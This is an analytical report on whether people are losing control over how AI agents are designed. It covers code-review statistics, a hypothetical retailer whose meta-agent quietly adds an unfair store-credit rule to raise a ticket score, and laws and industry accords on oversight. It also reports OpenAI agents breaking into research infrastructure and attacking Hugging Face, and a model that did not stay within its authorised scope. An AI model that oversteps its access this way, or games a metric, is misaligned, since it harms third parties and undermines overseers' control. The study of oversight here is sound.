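AI has hurt some businesses. New questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, fell from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. Questions had already fallen by more than a third between 2017 and 2022, so AI doesn't explain the whole decline. At the freelance marketplace Fiverr, active buyers fell by 21.9% in a year, and management partly blamed AI. These cases show how quickly customers can leave when a different kind of product does the job, but they offer little evidence about competition between two similar agents when one has a slightly better harness.

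### Laboratories, agent vendors and ordinary firms

The pressure is probably strongest among AI laboratories and the specialised vendors that build on their models. For them, the agent is the product, and each new model gives competitors another chance to overtake them. Some of their customers can switch easily, so even a lead of a few weeks can win business. Cursor, for example, lets its users change models mid-conversation, and one of its engineers studies what makes developers do so partway through a task.

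Laboratories still have other protection because they own the models, can train a model and a harness together, and have many customers. A small vendor that mainly sells a harness has less protection. Premise 4 could well be true for that vendor if its engineers take weeks to do what a rival's search does overnight and its customers can leave freely.

Most firms use agents only to help them sell something else. Suppose the retailer has annual sales of 80 million dollars. A permanent five-point lead in resolving complaints would be worth 40,000 dollars a year to a competitor of the same size, or 0.05% of sales. Passing all of that on to customers would cut the price of a 40-dollar order by 2 cents. Delivery times, product range and rent would matter far more. The gain would be larger for a bank or an insurer whose agents did much of the core work, and a 90% cut in the cost of that work could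 be decisive.

An ordinary firm can also switch later. If human design turned out to be a serious handicap, the retailer could buy a better agent or run its own search. It would lose some money in the meantime but would probably survive, so waiting is much safer than premise 4 implies. Human design could still disappear, though, because competition could lead every retailer to give it up without driving any of them out of business.

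## Are people already losing authority over agent design?

A firm can lose control of its agents' design gradually, through many small choices made for convenience, without any manager deciding to give it up. If that is already happening, firms may end up letting AI design their agents even where competition doesn't force them to.

### Authorship and authority

Authority over a design lies with whoever can reject it, even if they didn't write it. A newspaper editor may write none of the articles and still decide what the paper prints. Figures on how much code AI writes therefore don't by themselves show that people have lost control.

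But an engineer in charge of an agent, like the editor, needs time to examine the work, enough knowledge to find fault with it, and something to use instead, such as an earlier version that works. Heavy use of AI can erode all three while the engineer keeps the formal right to reject a design.

### How the retailer could lose control of its agent

Suppose the online retailer starts its complaints agent in January.

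1. **January.** An engineer asks a coding assistant to set up the agent. It proposes a planner, a drafter, a checker and a memory of each customer. The design works by lunchtime, so she never asks for alternatives. She has accepted a default architecture without choosing one.
2. **May.** A meta-agent now proposes 60 changes a week, and she has time to read about 15 of them properly. She approves the rest if the score on the 300 past tickets goes up.
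3. **September.** She leaves. Her successor has only ever worked on the agent through the assistant. One change makes the memory record which customers accept store credit without arguing, and the drafter then offers those customers credit before a refund. More tickets close. The successor sees the better score but doesn't know the code well enough to ask why it improved.
4. **December.** A customer notices that people who complain loudly get cash and polite people get credit. The retailer wants to remove the rule, but eleven later changes use the same notes, and the agent fails many of its tests without them. The rule stays until somebody can untangle it.

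The 200-dollar refund limit never changed, and a person approved every version. The retailer still ended up with a refund policy that nobody there had chosen and that it couldn't easily reverse.

The January step has the least evidence behind it. Nobody seems to have measured how often engineers accept the first architecture an assistant proposes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) does describe a similar division of labour, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The later steps have better evidence, mostly from software development in general.

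### What the laboratories report

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

A second self-reported figure covers research as well as code. Anthropic rated 1% of its AI research and development at level 4 of Epoch AI's scale in March and 26% in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. At level 4, Claude does most of a task under human supervision. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work overall.

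Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise and approve such work without understanding the result. The 26% could therefore describe researchers who examine every important choice, or ones who approve the work after glancing at a chart.

Agents do so much work that it is difficult for people to examine it closely. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That month it screened more than a billion of their decisions, over 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000. People can write the rules for this screening, but they can't review decisions at that rate themselves.

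Even a single project can strain a reviewer. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. At ten minutes each, just reading the fixes would have taken more than three working weeks. The errors became a thousand times rarer, so the work was useful, but we can't infer from that how well anyone at Anthropic understands the new code.

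Some staff at the laboratories say they have lost track of their own work. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code and that his colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven research. These are individual impressions, and people who feel uneasy may be more likely to write about it.

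### When volume outruns review

The most detailed evidence on review comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

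| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. They reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because both the total and the unreviewed share rose. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved about twice as many without comment.

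He et al. conclude that code quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This doesn't show that review remained good. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, so weaker scrutiny can keep the rate low. The study also has no data on incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. In the retailer's case, the rule about store credit would have counted as a success on all of these measures, since the team merged it and never reverted it or had to fix it.

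The share of pull requests that the company didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, which could be a sign that people were still exercising authority. Reviewers may have rejected more of them, or developers may have abandoned more AI drafts once drafts took almost no effort to produce. AI-written pull requests also received slightly more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, so reviewers didn't approve them automatically.

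Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers seem to be writing about as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code.

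Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed also fell less than the comments did. It stayed at about 80% where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use, and was typically eight points lower where they did. That gap disappeared when they gave every contributor equal weight. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that submit them automatically in large numbers. A meta-agent that rewrites a harness every night is more like those accounts than like a developer with an assistant.

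#### Building on work nobody reviewed

Gaps in review add up, because new designs depend on old ones. If people review a share *r* of all changes, and a new design relies on *k* earlier changes, the chance that someone has reviewed all of those changes is

r^k

If reviewers pick changes at random, then with the 89% coverage that He and colleagues' company started with, a design that relies on five earlier changes has a 56% chance of relying only on reviewed ones. With 68% coverage, the chance is 15%.

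Teams probably check the parts that everything else depends on more carefully, so the real figure should be better than this. But they can only do so if they know which parts those are, and a part's importance may not be clear at first. In January, the retailer's memory of its customers looked like a minor convenience.

### Do developers lose the knowledge they need to object?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the operators' skills deteriorate. Bodkin and colleagues cite two recent studies that are consistent with this concern.

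Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't finish significantly faster. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on language models when writing essays remembered less of their text and felt less ownership of it.

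Neither study shows that experienced engineers forget what they know. One would expect AI help to damage understanding most when someone is learning a new library, because the learner skips the practice. The results apply better to the retailer's new engineer, who never built the agent by hand, than to the one who left. If so, a firm may not notice the loss of understanding until its experienced staff leave.

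He et al. also cite contrary evidence from a controlled experiment by Borg et al. (2026), in which developers took over code that others had written with AI. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. They also cite a study by Martin-Lopez et al. (2026) that links AI assistance to weaker ownership and understanding among developers. These findings are compatible, because code can be readable even if the person responsible for it has never read it. In that case, someone can still recover the knowledge if the firm gives them time.

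Code review is one of the main ways knowledge spreads through a team. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This improves quality, but when an AI does the review, no additional person learns why the code is the way it is.

Informal teaching may be declining too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has dropped this year as researchers turn to agents, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, which it does, but it probably also means fewer people hear how the infrastructure works from those who built it.

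### Where people still decide

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Its usage data partly support this. Over the past six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning makes up only a tiny share of the text its agents produce.

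Neither figure measures authority very well. As Bodkin and colleagues note about such statistics, a person who types "it still crashes, try again" has intervened without understanding anything. Planning also takes few words. One sentence that picks an architecture can determine a hundred thousand lines of code, so an agent could make most of the important choices in a very small share of its output.

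Anthropic's data on its customers are consistent with OpenAI's claim. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people typically made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. In an earlier internal survey, most Anthropic employees said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. That survey predates the models behind this year's figures, so the share may have risen since.

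People at OpenAI have also shown that they can stop their systems. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used to train models, then brought it back with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This is strong evidence that people have authority over whether agents run, but weaker evidence that they have authority over how agents are designed, because people can switch a system off without understanding how it works.

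#### When experts rejected the agents' work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide the clearest case of people judging AI work and rejecting it. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished research papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

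The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak tests, and neither spent half of its budget for model use. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in much the same ways.

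AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later raised, but they listed the serious ones among many trivial ones. The agents then added caveats to their papers when they should have started again. The experts contributed by recognising which flaws were fatal. Designing an agent takes similar judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a harness needs another fix or a different architecture.

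The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also predates results with newer models such as Opus 5, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test, so its evidence that AI can't do open-ended research may soon be out of date.

Its findings about authority may hold for longer. The graders could reject the papers with confidence because they had spent months on the same questions. If researchers hand such questions to agents from the start, fewer people will have that experience, and it will be harder to reject papers confidently. Human judgement could weaken as people rely more on agents, even if it is better than the agents' today.

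### How to measure authority directly

Laboratories publish how much code AI writes, how many agents they run and how often people step in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) adds a measure of how well the company oversees its agents' actions. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading laboratory publishes anything on whether its staff understand what the agents produce. The retailer could take three measurements that would track design authority more closely.

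The retailer can count how many proposed designs its engineers reject and record why. A 2% rejection rate could mean that the meta-agent is excellent or that the engineers aren't reading its proposals. To find out, the retailer could slip twenty harness changes with a known flaw, such as an unfair refund rule, into the normal queue of a test copy over a few months. If the engineers catch eighteen, their review is an effective check, but if they catch only three, their approval is a formality, whatever the overall rejection rate.

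**Explanation.** Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination. An auditor picks a piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible how it is built, why they chose that design and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the questions. As a group, they must know the architecture, implementation and process in depth, but nobody has to explain what happens inside the language model.

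A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all designs would fail the examination, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of designs would fail, examining 17 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90. A retailer with a handful of agents can examine them all. Nobody has yet tried the method at a frontier laboratory, and the grading standards are untested.

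**Reversal.** Once a quarter, the retailer can switch a copy of its agent back to the last design that its staff fully understood, and record how long the switch takes and how much worse the agent performs. The drop in performance is what the retailer would lose by rejecting the newer design. If the old design's resolution rate is ten percentage points lower, going back costs the retailer about 1,500 dollars a week, at 2 dollars per resolved complaint and 400,000 conversations a year. A manager would pay that to get rid of an unfair rule. If the old design no longer works with the current order system, the retailer has lost the power to go back, even though it still has every earlier version on file.

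A team can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another, so it is useful to have all of them. For example, a team may be able to explain its agent perfectly but have no way to return to an earlier version, or it may be able to return to one within a minute without anyone knowing when it should.

### Competition or convenience?

He and colleagues' study is the best available evidence on what drives the change, because the company set a public target on a known date. Output barely moved soon after the announcement, whereas it should have jumped among users and non-users of AI alike if pressure from above were the main cause. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started to use AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching roughly double after nine months. This suggests that developers getting used to the tool contributed more to the change than the company's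 target did.

Pressure still mattered, since many developers first took up Claude Code in the wave that followed the announcement. Late in the study, the company also chose to start sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, apparently because human reviewers couldn't keep up. Convenience had produced many of the extra pull requests, and their volume then made it seem reasonable to remove people from part of the process.

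Anthropic's account fits this too. The company says it doesn't reward engineers for lines of code, and that they produce more code simply because AI writes more for them. But Anthropic operates in one of the most competitive industries in the world, and its engineers know that even without bonuses for output. Other firms apply pressure openly. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

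Comparing organisations could show whether competition or convenience is leading people to stop reading what their agents produce. If competition is responsible, firms in crowded markets should stop while public agencies and firms with captive customers keep reading. Review should decline at about the same speed everywhere once the tools arrive if the cause is convenience.

The retailer can stay in charge for little money. An engineer who spends one day a week reading harness changes might cost it $25,000 a year, about 0.03% of its $80 million in sales. If the changes arrive faster than the engineer can read them, the retailer can set the meta-agent to propose fewer. If the retailer stops reading them, the reason would probably be convenience rather than competition. A laboratory whose engineers each merge eight times as much code as they did two years ago has a harder choice, because reading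 all of it would mean hiring many reviewers or releasing new models later than its rivals.

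## Can law, audits or agreements keep people in charge of design?

A lab that slows down so that its staff can read what its agents build falls behind only if its rivals don't slow down too. A law that bound all the labs, or an agreement that each could check the others were keeping, would remove this pressure to keep pace. Premise 5 of the argument is that no law or agreement will do so.

As of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires that a person, rather than an AI, design an agent. They regulate how people oversee a system in use, or what its developer must write down and publish. Some American proposals would go further, but mainly for the laboratories that train the most advanced ("frontier") models.

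| Instrument | Status | What it mainly governs | Does it limit AI as a designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk management, records, oversight in use | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | No |
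| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | Compliance with safety duties | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies' internal controls and audits | No |
| SAFE AI Act, a federal bill | Discussion draft | Testing and release of frontier models | It could, at frontier laboratories |
| California's November recommendations | Not yet law | Oversight and emergency shutdown | They could, by capping computation |

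### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The retailer's refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, so the retailer mainly has to tell customers they are dealing with an AI system. An agent that screened the retailer's job applicants would be high-risk, and three of the Act's articles would affect its design.

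Article 9 requires a risk management process that lasts as long as the system is in use. The provider (the firm legally responsible for the system) must identify and reduce risks, set measures and thresholds in advance, and test the system against them. This covers the tests layer of design, but the article doesn't require a person to choose the thresholds.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. An annex lists what it must contain, including the key design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is meant to optimise. A firm that did not know why its screening agent contains two critics and a memory would find it hard to give those reasons itself. But it could ask a language model to write them, and the model can produce a fluent reason for any design, whether or not it is the real one.

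Article 14 requires human oversight only of the system in use. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A recruiter can have the power to overrule a rejection even if nobody at the firm knows why the harness ranks applicants as it does.

The Act may still discourage constant redesign. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities.) A firm that launches its screening agent in 2027 could therefore keep it outside the Act by leaving it alone, but might lose that exemption if it let a meta-agent rewrite the harness every week.

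Article 43 has a similar effect on systems already covered. A substantial modification requires a new compliance assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. It is unclear whether harness evolution is "learning" in this sense. If it is, firms would have good reason to define in advance what a search may alter, as Google's researchers did when they restricted their search to one module at a time.

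### The American state laws

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same few measures in American and international rules for frontier developers. Developers must write and publish a safety framework, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. A laboratory could meet all of these requirements even if AI did all of its design work.

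These laws also don't apply to ordinary firms. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its most extensive duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The retailer trains no models and has sales of $80 million.

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A laboratory whose models help build their successors therefore has to describe how it manages that risk, but it doesn't have to stop using them this way.

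Tam's *United States* notes that Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits from 2028. An auditor can only check a company against its legal duties and its own commitments. If the company's framework doesn't specify who reviews new designs, the auditor has nothing to check on that point. But if the company promises in its framework that a named engineer will understand and approve each design, a yearly audit makes that promise much harder to neglect.

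Two California bills from 2025 address who checks AI systems. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. That defence could weaken human authority over design, because a certified developer has less reason to worry about gaps in its staff's understanding. The defence would help keep people in charge only if certifiers also tested that understanding.

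### Proposals that would reach design

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest of the new federal bills that would set up a regulator. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a bill passed in January 2027 would do little before the summer of 2028.

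California may act sooner. On 18 November the state published recommendations for new safety laws (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says they would let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than "meaningful" oversight, but inspectors would need a way to tell AI research from other work on the same chips. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to follow through.

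Representative Ro Khanna plans a blunter measure, a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Its effect on agent design would depend on how it defines "self-improving". If the term covers a harness that edits itself while the model stays fixed, the ban could apply to the retailer's overnight search as well as to OpenAI's laboratories.

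None of these proposals is law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. Companies also try to shape the rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than an existing proposal and put the company's business interests first.

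### Making an unexplained design expensive

A firm can have good reason to understand its agent even if no rule requires it to, because it may be liable for what the agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The damages were only about 650 Canadian dollars, but a retailer whose agent gives thousands of customers the same wrong answer would face a larger bill.

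The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. A firm that can't explain its own design will find that presumption hard to rebut. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would matter for an agent that controls a heating system but not for one that refuses refunds.

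Let *g* be the yearly gain from an AI-made design, *a* the extra cost of auditing a design that nobody can explain, Δ*q* the increase in the yearly chance of losing a lawsuit, and *L* the cost of losing one. The unexplained design pays only if

g > a + ΔqL

The retailer's five-point lead in resolving complaints was worth 40,000 dollars a year. Suppose that an auditor charges 15,000 dollars more because she has to test the agent's behaviour at length, and that the chance of losing a 1.5-million-dollar case rises by two percentage points, which costs 30,000 dollars a year on average. The retailer could instead pay an engineer 25,000 dollars a year to read and understand the changes. If that removes the extra costs, the options compare like this:

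| Design | Gain | Cost of understanding it | Extra audit and liability costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human design | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI design that nobody can explain | $40,000 | $0 | $45,000 | −$5,000 |
| AI design that staff understand | $40,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

With these invented figures, liability and audits make it worth paying people to understand and control the design, but not to do the designing. A human's design can be just as expensive as an AI's if the only engineer who understood it has left.

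Liability works badly when the harm is small and spread across many people. A customer who got store credit instead of a 15-dollar refund won't sue, and probably won't know that the agent treated other people better. Liability works better for large, visible damage. Wiblin reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

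Contracts can put some of this pressure on firms that the frontier laws don't cover. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting duties, to restrict what their AI systems may access, and to have a way to switch off autonomous functions.

### What companies have promised, and what they did

At the end of September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by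 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The controls are meant to stop models from doing things such as hacking other systems, so a laboratory where AI makes every design decision could still pass an audit of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord isn't a law and sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits. No regulator can enforce the accord or the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

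However, a leading firm can evidently choose to give up an advantage while its rivals keep going. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and says that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

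Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February, it dropped that pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The timing probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI stopped after its own agents had broken into another company's systems, when carrying on could have brought more attacks, lawsuits and hostile legislation. Anthropic changed its policy months before the summer's incidents, when the danger was still mostly hypothetical. The withdrawn pledge is therefore better evidence of how competition affects a promise in ordinary times, and the pauses of what a company will do after a scare. Neither pause gave design work back to people, and OpenAI's agents can go on designing as before when they restart.

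Anthropic's newest commitment is more relevant to design. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and that its chief executive, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors.

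If a laboratory produced a new frontier model every 91 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this work 15% of the time, and a 60-day wait 66% of the time. The previous model could continue the work during the wait, so the rule slows the cycle without making a person the designer.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay or the waiting period. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The newsletter adds that the company kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before it listed its shares. The criticism is fair about enforcement, but it doesn't show that the delay was false. The author accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

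### A game between two firms

Suppose two competing laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in charge of design or to delegate it to AI. Each earns 10 million dollars a quarter if both keep people in charge. Delegating has three effects:

- It saves the firm *b* = 1 million in design costs.
- It takes *s* = 4 million of business from a rival that hasn't delegated.
- It costs the firm *r* = 3 million on average in accidents, legal claims and lost trust.

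These are the resulting profits, in millions of dollars:

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **A delegates** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps people in charge, A earns 12 by delegating and 10 by not delegating. If B delegates, A earns 8 by delegating and 6 by not delegating. Whatever B does, A earns more by delegating, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

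In general, delegating is each firm's best reply to either choice when

b + s > r

and it leaves both worse off when *r* > *b*. If *r* is below *b*, delegation pays even without a rival and there is no dilemma. If *r* is above *b* + *s*, here 5 million, each firm keeps people in charge even when the other doesn't. Liability raises *r*, so stricter liability could be enough. OpenAI's September pause fits this case, because the Hugging Face attack had shown that the possible cost was much higher than it had seemed. For ordinary firms such as the retailer, *s* is small, since few shoppers choose a shop for its complaints software.

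A penalty works the same way. If a firm that delegates expects to pay 3 million, it earns 9 instead of 12 by delegating alone, and 5 instead of 8 when both delegate. Keeping people in charge then earns more in both cases (10 against 9, and 6 against 5). The expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, must exceed 2 million in this example. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed 8 million. SB 53's maximum of 1 million dollars per violation would be too little here even if every offender were caught.

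An agreement can work without a fine if each firm would respond to a breach by delegating too. A cheat gains 2 million for every quarter in which it stays undetected, and afterwards loses 2 million a quarter compared with honest cooperation. If the firms look *N* quarters ahead and detection takes *n* quarters, cheating pays only when

2n > 2(N − n), or n > N/2

Over three years, a cheat would have to hide for more than six quarters, but if the firms expect the market to be settled within half a year, a little over one quarter is enough. Agreements are therefore hardest to sustain when firms think a short lead will be decisive. Some people expect a short lead to be decisive soon. Wiblin cites evidence that AI could be doing essentially all the work of developing its successors by next summer.

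Detecting violations is more practical than it used to be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has been assessing Anthropic from the inside since October. It found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports. An evaluator that can estimate this speedup can probably also notice if a company secretly hands AI much more of the work. The finding also suggests that a laboratory would progress much more slowly if it abstained from using AI this way.

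The companies' own statements fit a slightly different game. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI also wants shared standards so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. These positions make sense if the companies fear being left behind more than they want to lead. Suppose a firm that delegates alone gains only 1 million of business, while its rival still loses 4 million. Delegating alone then earns 9 million, less than the 10 million from cooperating, so neither firm wants to break a pact it trusts the other to keep. But if either expects the other to delegate, it will delegate too.

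In that game, reliable information about rivals is enough for firms to cooperate, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty or the threat of retaliation. Anthropic's February decision is consistent with either game, because a firm that fears falling behind and a firm that wants to win would both refuse to pause alone. Regulators may also object under competition law if rivals privately agree to hold back a product, a problem that a statute would avoid.

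### Moving away, or signing without reading

A firm mostly can't escape the EU AI Act by moving its designers elsewhere, because the Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the European market, wherever its engineers or meta-agents work. To avoid it, the firm would have to give up its European customers. Wiblin argues similarly that laboratories can't move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state's rules can, with some limits, reach companies that do business there. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger danger to those rules than relocation.

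Rules tied to sales have less effect on work inside a laboratory. A company could run its automated research in a data centre abroad and sell only the finished model at home. To prevent this, a cap on computation would have to cover the whole company, and inspectors would need access to its foreign sites. Rivals in countries without such a rule could still delegate design to AI. Amodei uses this argument against a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours coordination with China on safety and continued limits on chip exports. That could slow both sides, but no agreement yet lets the United States or China check how much design work the other's laboratories leave to AI.

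If a law requires a person to approve each design, a firm can pay someone to sign without reading, which is cheaper than relocating. The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem for systems in use by requiring firms that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A similar rule for design would need a test of whether the signer has real control over the design. An inspector could use the same checks of rejection, explanation and reversal that the retailer can run on itself.

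Such a rule would slow firms down, and some would complain that it punishes them for using a better designer. A regulator could limit the rule to changes in goals, tests and permissions, and leave the prompts to the meta-agent. The retailer's engineer might then have to sign three changes a week instead of sixty, which is few enough to read.
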